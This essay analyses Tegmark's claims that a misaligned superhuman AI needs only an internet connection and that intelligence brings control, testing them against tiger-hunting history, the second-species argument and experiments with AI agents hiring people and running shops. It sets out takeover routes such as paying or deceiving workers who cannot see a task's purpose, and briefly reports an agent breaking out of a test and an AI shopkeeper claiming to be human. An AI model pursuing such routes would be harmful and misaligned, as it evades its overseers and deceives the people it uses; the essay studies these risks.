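# Tegmark's tiger argument that a dangerous AI needs no body

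## What Tegmark argued, and against which belief

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an artificial intelligence could be dangerous without having a robot body. He gave the argument its standard form in the first chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on the future of AI. He writes that an AI far more capable than people and misaligned with them, meaning that its goals conflict with theirs, would need only an internet connection to cause trouble. He adds that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. The two remarks together take up less than a page. Some people who repeat them treat them as one argument, though they answer different beliefs and rest on different premises.

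Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in the spring of 2014 with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty people came to the first meeting, at Tegmark's house, and broadly agreed that the institute's first big goal should be to make research on AI safety mainstream. Many AI researchers at the time, he recalls, took talk of AI risk for Luddite scaremongering. This is why chapter 1 has a part headed "Misconceptions", in which he tries to clear up the disputes he thinks are mere misunderstandings so that people can focus on the ones where experts really disagree. The Future of Life Institute's undated web page *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* has nearly the same text.

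### The robot misconception

Tegmark argues against the way newspapers portray dangerous AI. He describes rolling his eyes at a Daily Mail headline in which the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that the rise of robots might be disastrous for mankind. He writes that he has lost count of similar articles, which typically show an evil-looking robot holding a weapon. In his view, this scenario combines three mistaken beliefs: that AI is dangerous if it becomes conscious, that it is dangerous if it turns evil, and that the danger lies in robots.

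Tegmark also argues that an AI can be dangerous without being conscious or evil. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference whether the car feels anything. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating ants, because they have other goals and are good at achieving them. On his view, people should worry about AI that is competent and has misaligned goals.

The book's summary of common myths lists the misconception that "Robots are the main concern." The belief that matters here goes a step further and holds that if the danger lies in robots, an AI that has no body and acts only through computers and networks is harmless. Tegmark quotes nobody who takes that step, and his evidence for the misconception is headlines, so it's hard to tell how many people hold this belief. But it is a natural thought, since a program has no hands to hurt anyone with.

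Tegmark pairs two of the mistakes with a related myth. The worry about consciousness goes with the idea that machines can't have goals, and he answers that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile would find that idea comforting. The robot misconception goes with the idea that machines can't control humans. He uses the tigers to argue against this second myth, only after he has finished discussing robots.

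### The internet argument

Against the robot misconception itself, Tegmark writes that misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. With an internet connection, a misaligned superhuman AI may be able to beat the financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders better than any human could, and develop weapons that people can't even understand.
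2. A superintelligent and very rich AI could easily pay or manipulate large numbers of people into doing its bidding without their realising it. This would hold even if robots were physically impossible.
3. Such actions are enough to cause people serious trouble.
4. Therefore a misaligned superhuman AI needs no robot body to cause people trouble.

Tegmark leaves step 3 unstated, and few would dispute it. The argument depends mostly on step 2. Trading, inventing and persuading are all work with information, which a computer can do without a body. Weapons have to be physically made, but the people whom the AI pays or fools can do that for it. In the book, though not on the web page, Tegmark compares this to *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 science fiction novel, in which an AI recruits a hacker and other criminals to free it from its restrictions.

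The web page also differs from the book in saying "misaligned superhuman intelligence" where the book says only "misaligned intelligence". The web page is clearer, because the argument relies on the AI being better than the people on the other side of each transaction. An AI of ordinary human ability with bad goals and an internet connection would be in roughly the position of a talented fraudster working from home, which is a familiar kind of threat.

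The argument is also more modest than it sounds. Tegmark writes that an internet connection "may enable" these things, and he concludes only that AI could cause trouble, which falls well short of conquest. A single working route would refute the belief that AI without robots is harmless. Whether any of the routes works is an empirical question, and Tegmark leaves the details to his fourth chapter.

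### The tiger argument

The myth that machines can't control humans gets an answer of its own. It is only two sentences long, and in steps it runs:

1. Humans control tigers.
2. They do so because they are smarter than tigers, not because they are stronger.
3. So intelligence enables control.
4. If people build machines smarter than themselves, they give up their position as the smartest beings on the planet.
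5. Therefore it is "possible that we might also cede control".

Tegmark states step 3 first and offers the tigers as an illustration of it. As evidence, humans and tigers are only one pair of species, and it is open to dispute whether intelligence explains the humans' success. Step 5 is hedged twice, with "possible" and "might". This is enough to answer the myth that machines *can't* control humans, because Tegmark needs to show only that it is possible. He does not conclude that the tigers prove a smarter AI would rule the world.

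A blog post, *myths about the risks of ai*, is a fair example of how the two arguments merge. Its author moves from the claim that robots are not the main concern straight to the tigers, by way of the remark that a body without intelligence can be controlled, and leaves out the internet connection altogether. The result looks like an argument that brains suffice without bodies. But humans have bodies! Every tiger in a cage is there because somebody with hands built the cage and somebody else with hands put the tiger in it. What the tigers illustrate is that the physically weaker party can win. To get from there to a party with no body at all, one needs the internet argument. The reverse mixture is less common but no better: the internet argument by itself gets you trouble, and it takes something like the tiger argument to suggest that the trouble could add up to control. (A review of the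 book on the neuroscience site Knowing Neurons avoids the problem by reporting the internet claim on its own.)

Mike Brock finds the same gap in a similar argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told NPR in 2015 that intelligence explains human power over other animals, and gave the example of the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that this gives the listener a picture of helplessness without explaining how it would come about. One would have to explain what the machine can accomplish, and how those accomplishments turn into power over people who may resist. The objection seems right when applied to the tiger comparison alone. Tegmark's four routes at least attempt this explanation, though each gets only one clause in the "Misconceptions" passage.

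Neither argument shows that an AI would want control. Tegmark assumes that the AI's goals are misaligned, and Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. The arguments also don't address whether a system needs a body and experience of the physical world to develop general intelligence, a separate debate that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes.

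### What "smarter" means

Tegmark's argument depends heavily on the word "smarter", which he uses in an unusually wide sense. He defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", general intelligence as the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning, and superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond the human level. He deliberately leaves "complex" vague because ability comes in degrees and he sees no use in drawing a line. The definition is also neutral about values, so a person can be very intelligent at hurting people.

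Tegmark denies that a single number such as an IQ could measure intelligence, because there are many goals. If one program plays only chess and another plays only Go, the question of which is more intelligent has no sensible answer. He accepts that a third program is more intelligent than both if it is at least as good as they are at every goal and better at one or more.

It isn't obvious that humans are smarter than tigers by that test. A human without tools is very bad at catching a deer in the dark. A human with a lamp and a rifle does better than the tiger, but then the measure of the human's intelligence includes the lamp, the rifle and the society that makes them. Most people who hear "we're smarter than tigers" probably think of something narrower, which we can call cognitive ability. This is skill at learning, reasoning and planning, apart from the tools, knowledge and position a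 creature has.

The tiger argument makes a different claim depending on which sense of intelligence is used. Tegmark's table of definitions doesn't include "control", but his example suggests it means the ability to decide what happens to another party even when it resists. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish complex goals, "intelligence enables control" is close to true by definition, because controlling tigers is a complex goal. In the narrow sense of intelligence, it is a claim about how the world works and could be false. Tegmark doesn't fully separate the two senses. His table defines human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do any *cognitive task* at least as well as humans, but a chapter later he defines it as the ability to accomplish any *goal* at least as well as humans, which may require muscles, money or a factory.

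### From a rejected op-ed to the zoo

The list of four routes appeared before the book, in an op-ed that Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and Tegmark's colleague at MIT, proposed at the institute's first meeting to draw attention to AI risk. Tegmark brought in Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned the piece down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog, where it reached the top of the front page. In Britain, The Independent ran it on 1 May 2014 under a headline that began with Hawking's name.

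The four scientists wrote that "one can imagine" AI doing the four things, in almost exactly the words Tegmark later reused. Their list leads to a different point from his, which is that in the long term the impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The piece doesn't mention tigers, an internet connection or bodies.

By October 2015, Tegmark was describing three of the routes as things a human owner could do with an AI. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, a Scientific American interview that appeared with a picture of a robot arm, he imagined being the first person to own a superhuman AI. He would outsmart the stock markets, out-patent everybody and flood the web with articles about how great he was, and so gain enormous power that nobody had voted to give him. In the book two years later, the AI itself gets rich.

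The animal comparison has also changed as Tegmark and his institute have retold it. Another of the institute's pages, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, has a version without tigers: people control the planet because they are the smartest, so would they be sure to stay in control if they were no longer the smartest? In a talk for Big Think, recorded after the book came out, Tegmark says that "intelligence is power" and that humans' power over tigers doesn't come from muscles or claws. He says it would be "perfectly plausible" for machines to control humanity if they could outsmart people at all tasks, which is slightly stronger wording than "possible that we might".

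Tegmark made the zoo comparison later, in an October 2025 interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. Nobel laureates and other well-known people had just signed a call to ban superintelligence until experts agree that it can be developed safely. He suggested going to the zoo and asking who is in the cages, the humans or the tigers. He also mentioned lions that don't understand how a rifle works, and the Neanderthals, for whom "things didn't go so well". He credited the computer pioneer Alan Turing with the view, in 1951, that superintelligent machines would be in charge by default. On 30 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, he used the zoo again in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, without naming the tigers. He said it "tends to be the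 smarter species that dominates", and called it "pretty obvious" that whoever wins a race to superintelligence will lose, along with everyone else.

Tegmark has mostly dropped the hedge he used in 2017, but he still uses the same example. He has also returned to talking about robots. In 2025 he asked listeners to think of superintelligence as "a new robot species", and in 2026 he talked about companies giving AI robotic bodies and, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), about robots that build more robots. These remarks are consistent with his internet argument, which says that robots are unnecessary but doesn't rule them out. However, they make the recent interviews a poor guide to what he argued about bodiless AI.

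Tegmark's tiger argument is easy to confuse with a comparison made by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. In an April 2025 television interview, which Nolan reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025), Hinton compared humanity to someone raising a very cute tiger cub. He said you should worry unless you can be very sure that it won't want to kill you when it grows up. In this comparison the AI is the tiger, and the worry is about what it will want, which Tegmark's argument doesn't address. The two comparisons are also in tension, because a grown tiger is dangerous to its owner through its strength, while by Tegmark's reasoning the owner would expect to stay in control by being smarter.

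## Why humans control tigers

For most of the time that people and tigers have lived near each other, neither controlled the other. People took about a century and a half to gain the control they have now. India has the best records of this change, and they are good enough to test Tegmark's claim that humans gained control by being smarter.

### The count in British India

The colonial government in India counted both the people killed by tigers and the tigers killed by people. According to *Snakes*, a news item printed in 1888, tigers killed 928 people in 1886, 90 more than the year before, while people killed 1,464 tigers, down from 1,855. The numbers were similar four decades later. *The Raj and the Paradoxes of Wildlife Conservation* (2015) cites government figures, issued in 1929, of 1,033 people killed by tigers in twelve months and 1,368 tigers shot or trapped. Human deaths were higher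 in some years, and the writer Mukund Belliappa puts the number for 1922 at more than 1,600.

By the usual estimate, more than 80,000 tigers were killed between 1875 and 1925. ThePrint credits this figure to the historian Mahesh Rangarajan. Imperial & Global Forum's *Shooting Tigers in Early 20th-Century India* (2018) calls it a "popular estimation", apparently to signal doubt, but it averages about 1,600 tigers a year, which fits the official counts well.

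The number of living tigers is much less certain. The naturalist E. P. Gee estimated that India had about 40,000 tigers around 1900 and 4,000 by 1964, figures that Imperial & Global Forum also gives. Nobody could have counted tigers in 1900, so the first number is a guess. If it is roughly right, hunters were killing about 4 percent of the tigers each year around that time. Tigers breed fairly fast, so the loss of forest and prey probably caused much of the rest of the decline.

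India had 3,682 tigers in 2022, up from 1,706 in 2010, according to Sur's *When the British Killed India's Tigers* (2025). Open Magazine's *PM Modi Marks Global Tiger Day* (2026) puts India's share of the world's tigers at nearly 70 percent, so the world total is probably a little over 5,000. Tigers still kill about 76 people a year in India, based on Discover Wildlife's count of 378 deaths from 2020 to 2024. The country now has several times the population it had in 1886.

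### The same brain in three situations

A tiger can kill an unarmed person alone in the forest, even though the person is much smarter. One tigress, the Champawat man-eater, killed 200 people in Nepal and 235 in India, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Tigers at the Gate*, before the hunter Jim Corbett shot her in 1907.

A village can fight a tiger better than one person can. In Assam in November 2024, villagers with sticks and stones injured a tigress so badly that she lost an eye, according to the animal rights group Beauty Without Cruelty. People with fire and spears can hold their ground against tigers, but for centuries they managed little more than that. Rangarajan (2014), in *Animal Pasts, Humanised Futures*, describes a cycle in which peasants cleared land and the jungle grew back when rivers shifted, the rains failed or tax demands drove the farmers away.

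The state then brought rifles and public money to the killing of tigers. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company was paying ten rupees for every tiger killed in its provinces, according to an account of 1808 in ThePrint, and Europeans stationed where tigers were common generally doubled the reward. Later administrations had spring guns, traps and an official "Tiger Slayer". Rangarajan associates British rule, especially after the revolt of 1857, with a more complete domination of the countryside than any before it.

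Even this worked slowly. Bad shots maimed tigers that then turned to eating people, as Belliappa notes, so rifles at first made some places more dangerous. In 1908 the number of people killed by wild animals in British India rose by 200 to 2,166, despite new railways and cleared jungle, according to *Show Wild Animals*, an old newspaper item that cites the Lancet. When the number of tigers killed fell by a fifth between 1885 and 1886, with no drop in human intelligence, the general explanation was that the rewards were too small for hunters to bother.

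The best evidence of control comes from after people changed their minds. In 1973 Indira Gandhi's government started Project Tiger, which set up sanctuaries around India, and tiger numbers eventually recovered. Nepal's rose from 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, according to IANS's *From 121 in 2009 to 429 in 2026, Nepal witnesses significant increase* (2026). If a species declines when governments pay for dead tigers and recovers when they pay for wardens, then people control it, even though individual tigers still get the better of individual people. (They do so more often lately: nearly a quarter of India's tigers live outside the reserves, and attacks are rising, as Nitnaware (2026), in *Rethinking conservation*, reports.)

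The human brain hardly changed between the lone villager and the colonial state. What changed was the number of people acting together, their tools, and the institutions that paid and directed them. Because intelligence is the same on both sides of this comparison, the comparison can't show that intelligence had little to do with controlling tigers, as a HackerNoon column argues against Tegmark: "We put tigers in cages because we have cages." Similarly, if every plant in a greenhouse gets the same light and some get more water, the water explains the differences in growth, but all the plants still need light. To find out what intelligence contributes, one has to vary it too, by asking what tigers would have done with the rifles.

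### Would a lion use a rifle?

In *Tool use and intelligence*, a published conversation, researchers Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor debate the claim that intelligence is the only advantage humans have over lions. Baumann finds the claim confused. He argues that the advantage comes from weapons, which emerged from thousands of years of cultural evolution as people copied, improved and passed on what others had worked out. In his view, a single human without technology rules the Earth no more than a lion does. Billions of people have worked to make each of us more powerful, and lions were unlucky that nobody did the same for them.

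Gloor answers that the lion could not have used the tools. He asks whether there is really a possible world full of tools made for lions, where lions make our lives miserable all day. Baumann says there is, at least for chimps or elephants, though he means only that it's physically possible. Gloor thinks that even a society determined to produce highly capable chimpanzees wouldn't get very far. He seems right, because a creature without enough cognitive ability can't take part in the process that makes tools worth having.

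Gloor's more interesting claim is that the usefulness of intelligence depends on its surroundings. Extra intelligence helps little where there are few tools. A lion would eat Einstein, though perhaps not a local hunter who knows about lions, and a superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Intelligence helps much more when there are many tools, plentiful data, a lawful and varied environment, much left to discover, and a common language, such as a programming language, that lets one insight work in many places. Gloor concedes that better tools have shrunk the best poker players' edge, but he attributes this to the game being narrow and close to solved. He infers that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as society advances technologically.

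If intelligence and tools multiply each other like this, we can't say how much of humans' control comes from each, just as we can't say how much of a field's area comes from its length. Baumann calls the disagreement mostly semantic and accepts that intelligence correlates strongly with power in today's world. For him, the open question about AI is whether it could gain access to humanity's tools and knowledge. He finds this plausible for what is on Wikipedia, but less plausible for unwritten know-how and for tools that require a physical body.

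### Gorillas, elephants and moths

Tegmark's tiger example is one version of a wider argument, which AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out in general form. The argument is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities, that AI will surpass those abilities, and that humans will therefore lose control over the future. Stuart Russell's version, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is the "gorilla problem", which asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, and admits that it is "very far from airtight logic".

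The argument isn't airtight, partly because intelligence and dominance don't seem to go together among other animals. The online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are killed by them fairly often, so the smarter animal doesn't reliably win that conflict. AI Impacts gives the weaker example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. It is weaker because elephants want nothing that moths could keep from them, so the two aren't in conflict.

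According to the essay, humans control tigers because humans crossed some threshold that no other animal has crossed. Several commenters think the threshold was the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations. If so, human control of tigers is evidence of what happens when only one side has crossed the threshold, but not much evidence about people and a superintelligence, which would both have crossed it. There could be a higher threshold, but the essay leaves that question open, and the history of tigers provides no evidence about it.

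Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives culture the most weight. Katja Grace, who is also the main author of the AI Impacts page, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, accumulated over time. Grace argues that an AI that merely matches one human mind would therefore get almost no power from its own intelligence. Being somewhat smarter would also help less than people imagine. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann was one of them.

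This objection is much weaker against an AI that has learned from the internet, because such an AI would have some of Bob's advantages over Alice. Grace's best guess is that AI systems easily do better than humans at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating, which would leave them better placed than the simple story about individual intelligence suggests. They may still lack social and legal standing. A person's power depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and on whether they have legal rights. People could refuse an AI all of this. That part of the objection survives, because intelligence does not by definition determine what people choose to allow.

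### Einstein's cat and the emus

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, challenges the link between intelligence and control with two stories in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk. In the first, Einstein wants to put his cat in a carrier, but the cat doesn't want to go. His genius doesn't help, so he has to use force, which the cat could resist fairly well. In the second, Australian soldiers of the 1930s set out in trucks with machine guns to massacre emus, but the birds scattered and the army lost.

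Matthew Gray answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He writes that Einstein could train the cat with rewards, given time. More importantly, people, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so one can persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text or speech. As for the emus, Gray argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. For example, humans once fought rats with clubs and cats, but now use traps, poison and birth control.

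The history of tiger hunting supports Gray's point about repeated encounters, but it should bother anyone who expects a quick victory. The East India Company was paying bounties by 1808, yet tigers were still killing a thousand people a year in the 1920s. Humans could lose so many encounters and still prevail because no tiger ever worked out that people were being paid to hunt it. Humans might work out that an AI was organising a similar campaign against them. Nick Bostrom, quoted by AI Impacts, similarly says that chimpanzees never switched humanity off because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. He adds that a superintelligence would do this much better than humans. It probably would, but humans would be harder to outplan than tigers because they also plan and are far better organised, though they are also far easier to bribe.

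### Do the smartest rule?

Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, made a different objection in a tweet, calling it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. He argued that the smartest people don't dominate the rest, and that politicians often have staff who are smarter than they are and don't want their job. In his view, the wish to dominate comes from evolution. Chimpanzees and wolves have it because they are social animals with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, don't. He said people will build AI to be like the smart staff members.

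LeCun seems right that the smartest people don't rule. By Grace's very rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is an advantage but doesn't put them in charge. A common explanation is that humans are too similar in ability for the effect of intelligence on power to show. Grace doubts this because in chess, for example, the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and random moves. A more relevant explanation may be that people in one society share tools and institutions, so money and position can outweigh a difference in intelligence. Humans and tigers shared no institutions, but an AI would have to work inside human society, at least at first, so in that respect a clever employee is a closer comparison than a tiger.

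LeCun's point about the wish to dominate is less convincing, because one party can end up dominating another just by competing with it for something both need. *The Raj and the Paradoxes of Wildlife Conservation* argues that the British in India had mainly practical reasons for protecting elephants, which were useful to the colonial economy and administration, and for exterminating tigers, which threatened both. A peasant could clear forest to make a field without wishing to dominate the animals that lived there. Some people did have the urge LeCun describes. Rangarajan writes that princes who could no longer make war turned their martial energies on the animals. Yet their hunting parks preserved some tiger habitat by keeping farmers out, and many of today's reserves grew from those parks and from colonial forest reserves.

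An AI like LeCun's contented staff member would have no goals that conflict with its employer's, whereas Tegmark's argument assumes an AI that has such goals. If LeCun's objection works, it gives a reason to expect that the AI Tegmark describes won't exist, but it doesn't address what that AI could do if it did.

### What the rifle needed besides a brain

Baumann would keep "intelligence" for innate cognitive ability and call the ability to achieve goals "power". If Tegmark's wide sense of "smarter" is replaced with "more powerful", his premise is only that humans control tigers because they have more power than tigers. Tegmark next supposes that people build machines smarter than themselves. This is much harder to grant in the wide sense, because the machines would already have to be better than people at getting things done in the world, including physical things, which is what someone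 who thinks AI is harmless without robots denies.

If "smarter" means cognitive ability, the step about machines is easy to accept, and history supports a qualified version of the premise about tigers. Humans eventually gained control of tigers by building up tools and organising in large numbers, which their cognitive ability made possible. Gray thinks the definitions matter little, and he remarks that designing and aiming a rifle are both cognitive tasks. That is true, but forging the barrel and carrying the rifle into the forest also take physical work.

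A comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that elephants and killer whales also have culture but may lack the anatomy to discover fire and farming. If this is right, hands helped humans get ahead. Human control of tigers can't show whether intelligence would have been enough without hands, because humans have both. It shows that superior strength is unnecessary, but leaves open whether a body is necessary. Cegłowski gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed and so could not have put an unwilling cat in a carrier, however well he understood the cat. Gray replies that an AI could hire somebody to do it.

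The official who set the rewards for killing tigers is the closest historical parallel to a controller without a body. He didn't need to be strong, and he may never have seen a wild tiger. But he depended on hunters who could do the physical work and wanted the money, and in 1886, when the rewards were too small, they killed fewer tigers.

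## How software with an internet connection gets physical things done

The official who paid for dead tigers worked from an office, as do most people who run anything large. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that the leader of an organisation could now do all their work remotely, and argue that confining an AI to the internet therefore limits it much less than one might think. They acknowledge that until robots become as dexterous and common as humans, a rogue AI would need people to act in the physical world and would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. But it could pay individuals or companies to do things for it, or influence the few people at the top of a hierarchy, who would then direct everyone below them.

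A thought experiment makes the same case on a larger scale. Suppose a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet tries to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. It would be odd to feel safe just because they can't set foot on Earth. But the comparison assumes that these people can open bank accounts, rent buildings and sign contracts here, or get somebody to do it for them, and showing that a bodiless AI could do the same is most of what the argument requires.

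The example of the remote leader raises the same problem. People follow a chief executive's instructions over video because the law, a board and a bank recognise the executive's position, and because colleagues have learned to trust the executive. If an equally intelligent stranger sent the same instructions from the same laptop, nobody would act on them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, support this objection by separating cognitive ability from resources and from authority, which is the power to decide on somebody else's behalf. They add that a system's practical influence can exceed its formal authority, since it may sway the person who has the right to decide.

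Money and persuasion can make up for part of what the stranger lacks. A courier will deliver a package for someone who has no seat on a board. Loyalty and the legal power to sign things are harder to buy. How far money gets a bodiless AI is no longer purely theoretical, because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software, accounts and online services, have started to hire people.

### Hiring a stranger

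To have a stranger do a physical job, an agent has to get money, describe the task, find a worker, check the work and pay. The website RentAHuman, which the software developers Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani opened on 1 February 2026, lets software do all of this except get the money. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent that somebody has connected to the site can search the list, message a person and pay in cryptocurrency once the job is done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the site's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July 2026.

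The agent usually works for a company or developer, which presumably supplies the money. A misaligned AI acting against its owner would have to earn or steal its own money.

Semafor mentions advertisements for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to bring more, a small but complete example of what Tegmark had in mind.

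*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives a more typical picture, based on the 303 listings that the site showed publicly on 20 February 2026. The median pay was $25 per worker, and programs had posted 32.7% of the listings through the site's interfaces for software. AIs may not have posted all of these on their own initiative, because a person can write a script that posts listings or approve each one an agent posts. The true share of automated posting could also be higher than 32.7%, because an agent that operates an ordinary web browser would be counted as a human.

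Some of the listings look automated. Among the accounts that posted by program, the busiest put up 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". An account called Clawdia posted a request for someone to stand at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, Bubo Dangerson, wrote "I need a body" in a listing that offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, including screw positions and camera holes, and 31 people applied.

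Finding willing people is the easy part. Mehta and Deshkumar give two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953, and by either count more than 100 people applied for every place that a requester filled. How many places requesters filled is harder to establish. The authors write that 295 of the 303 listings, or 97.4%, were filled or partly filled. This can't be right, because they also report that 168 listings were still open and 50 cancelled, which leaves only 85. The 295 is almost certainly the number of *places* filled. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and together the listings offered 12,049 places, so the share filled was about 2.4%. (They also give a fill rate of 0.8%, which matches neither figure.)

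Requesters had marked 37 listings (12.2%) as completed, but 35 of these showed no place filled, so "completed" may often mean only that somebody closed the listing. One of the two authors did a job that involved following an Instagram page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted his application or paid him.

An employer that can't inspect work in person has trouble checking it. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined how requesters deal with this problem, using 779 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Human coders found that 48.5% of the listings required action in the physical world. Requesters asked for a photo as proof in 37.1% of listings, a video in 26.6%, and proof of the worker's identity in 30.9%. Among the 72 listings whose requester was labelled "agent" or "bot", 75.0% required physical action,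 compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. This is only weak evidence for the plausible idea that agents seek physical help more than people do, because the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, and the labels don't establish that an AI acted alone.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself for hire to AI agents in February and earned nothing in two days. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he asked for $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Every job he tried turned out to be advertising for an AI start-up. Futurism likewise found that the most popular job on the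 site was holding up a sign in a public place, and that human handlers were often directing the agent that did the hiring.

RentAHuman mostly generates publicity, though it has led to a few real errands. It has plenty of workers but lacks employers with money and useful work to offer. For an AI without a body, the supply of workers is what matters. We shouldn't infer too much from the long queues, though, since people who would carry a sign for $25 might refuse a job that looked dangerous or strange.

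Tegmark argues that an AI could get people to do its bidding without their realising it, and the evidence for this is quite good. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of the 303 listings described the requester as human, including every one that a program had posted. Workers also aren't shown what a task is for. An automated system posted seven of the listings, which were for phoning a public library and reporting its opening hours. Somebody who took that job could not have told whether the information was for writing a travel guide or planning a burglary.

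### Running a shop

Running a business is harder than running an errand, because the same people have to keep turning up and mistakes add up. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI for safety, to have its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the goods and set the prices, and people stocked the shelves. Claude was good at finding suppliers, even for Dutch specialities, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to be worth hiring.

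The AI's lack of hands did not cause these failures. Tegmark assumes an AI that outclasses the people it deals with, but the customers in Anthropic's office outclassed this one. The AI did somewhat better within half a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the shop profitable in its second phase, though people could still manipulate the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters got a similar machine to give away its whole stock.

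In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna, which runs on Claude models. Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also muddled their schedules and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling stock, prices and suppliers while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

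A second agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, read the applications, held interviews by phone and made offers. It was less successful at buying food. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays a report that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

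Anyone standing in that kitchen would have noticed that it had no stove. Missing such things is a real disadvantage of having no body. The comparison with a remote leader is misleading here, because the leader has usually been in a kitchen. An AI that acts through other people also needs them to tell it what is there. Mona's staff did so freely, since they had no reason not to. An AI that had to hide its purpose from its workers would probably get less of this help, or would have to ask odd questions.

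The commercial results are mixed, though many human shopkeepers do no better in their first year. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports good business in the café's first weeks. According to Slashdot's summary, the San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast when a reporter visited in September.

In August 2026, Luna decided to fire a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of the policy it had written itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. JURIST notes that no legal system treats a hiring AI as a person, so someone else has to be the employer. The shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with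 guaranteed pay.

Luna has a manager's job, but a human company signs for it and can stop it. This part of the objection about leaders is hard to overcome with money. An AI whose owner had turned against it would need a person or company willing to act as its front. Human criminals regularly find such people, so it doesn't seem impossible, but each one could ask questions or go to the police.

### Accounts, arguments and theorems

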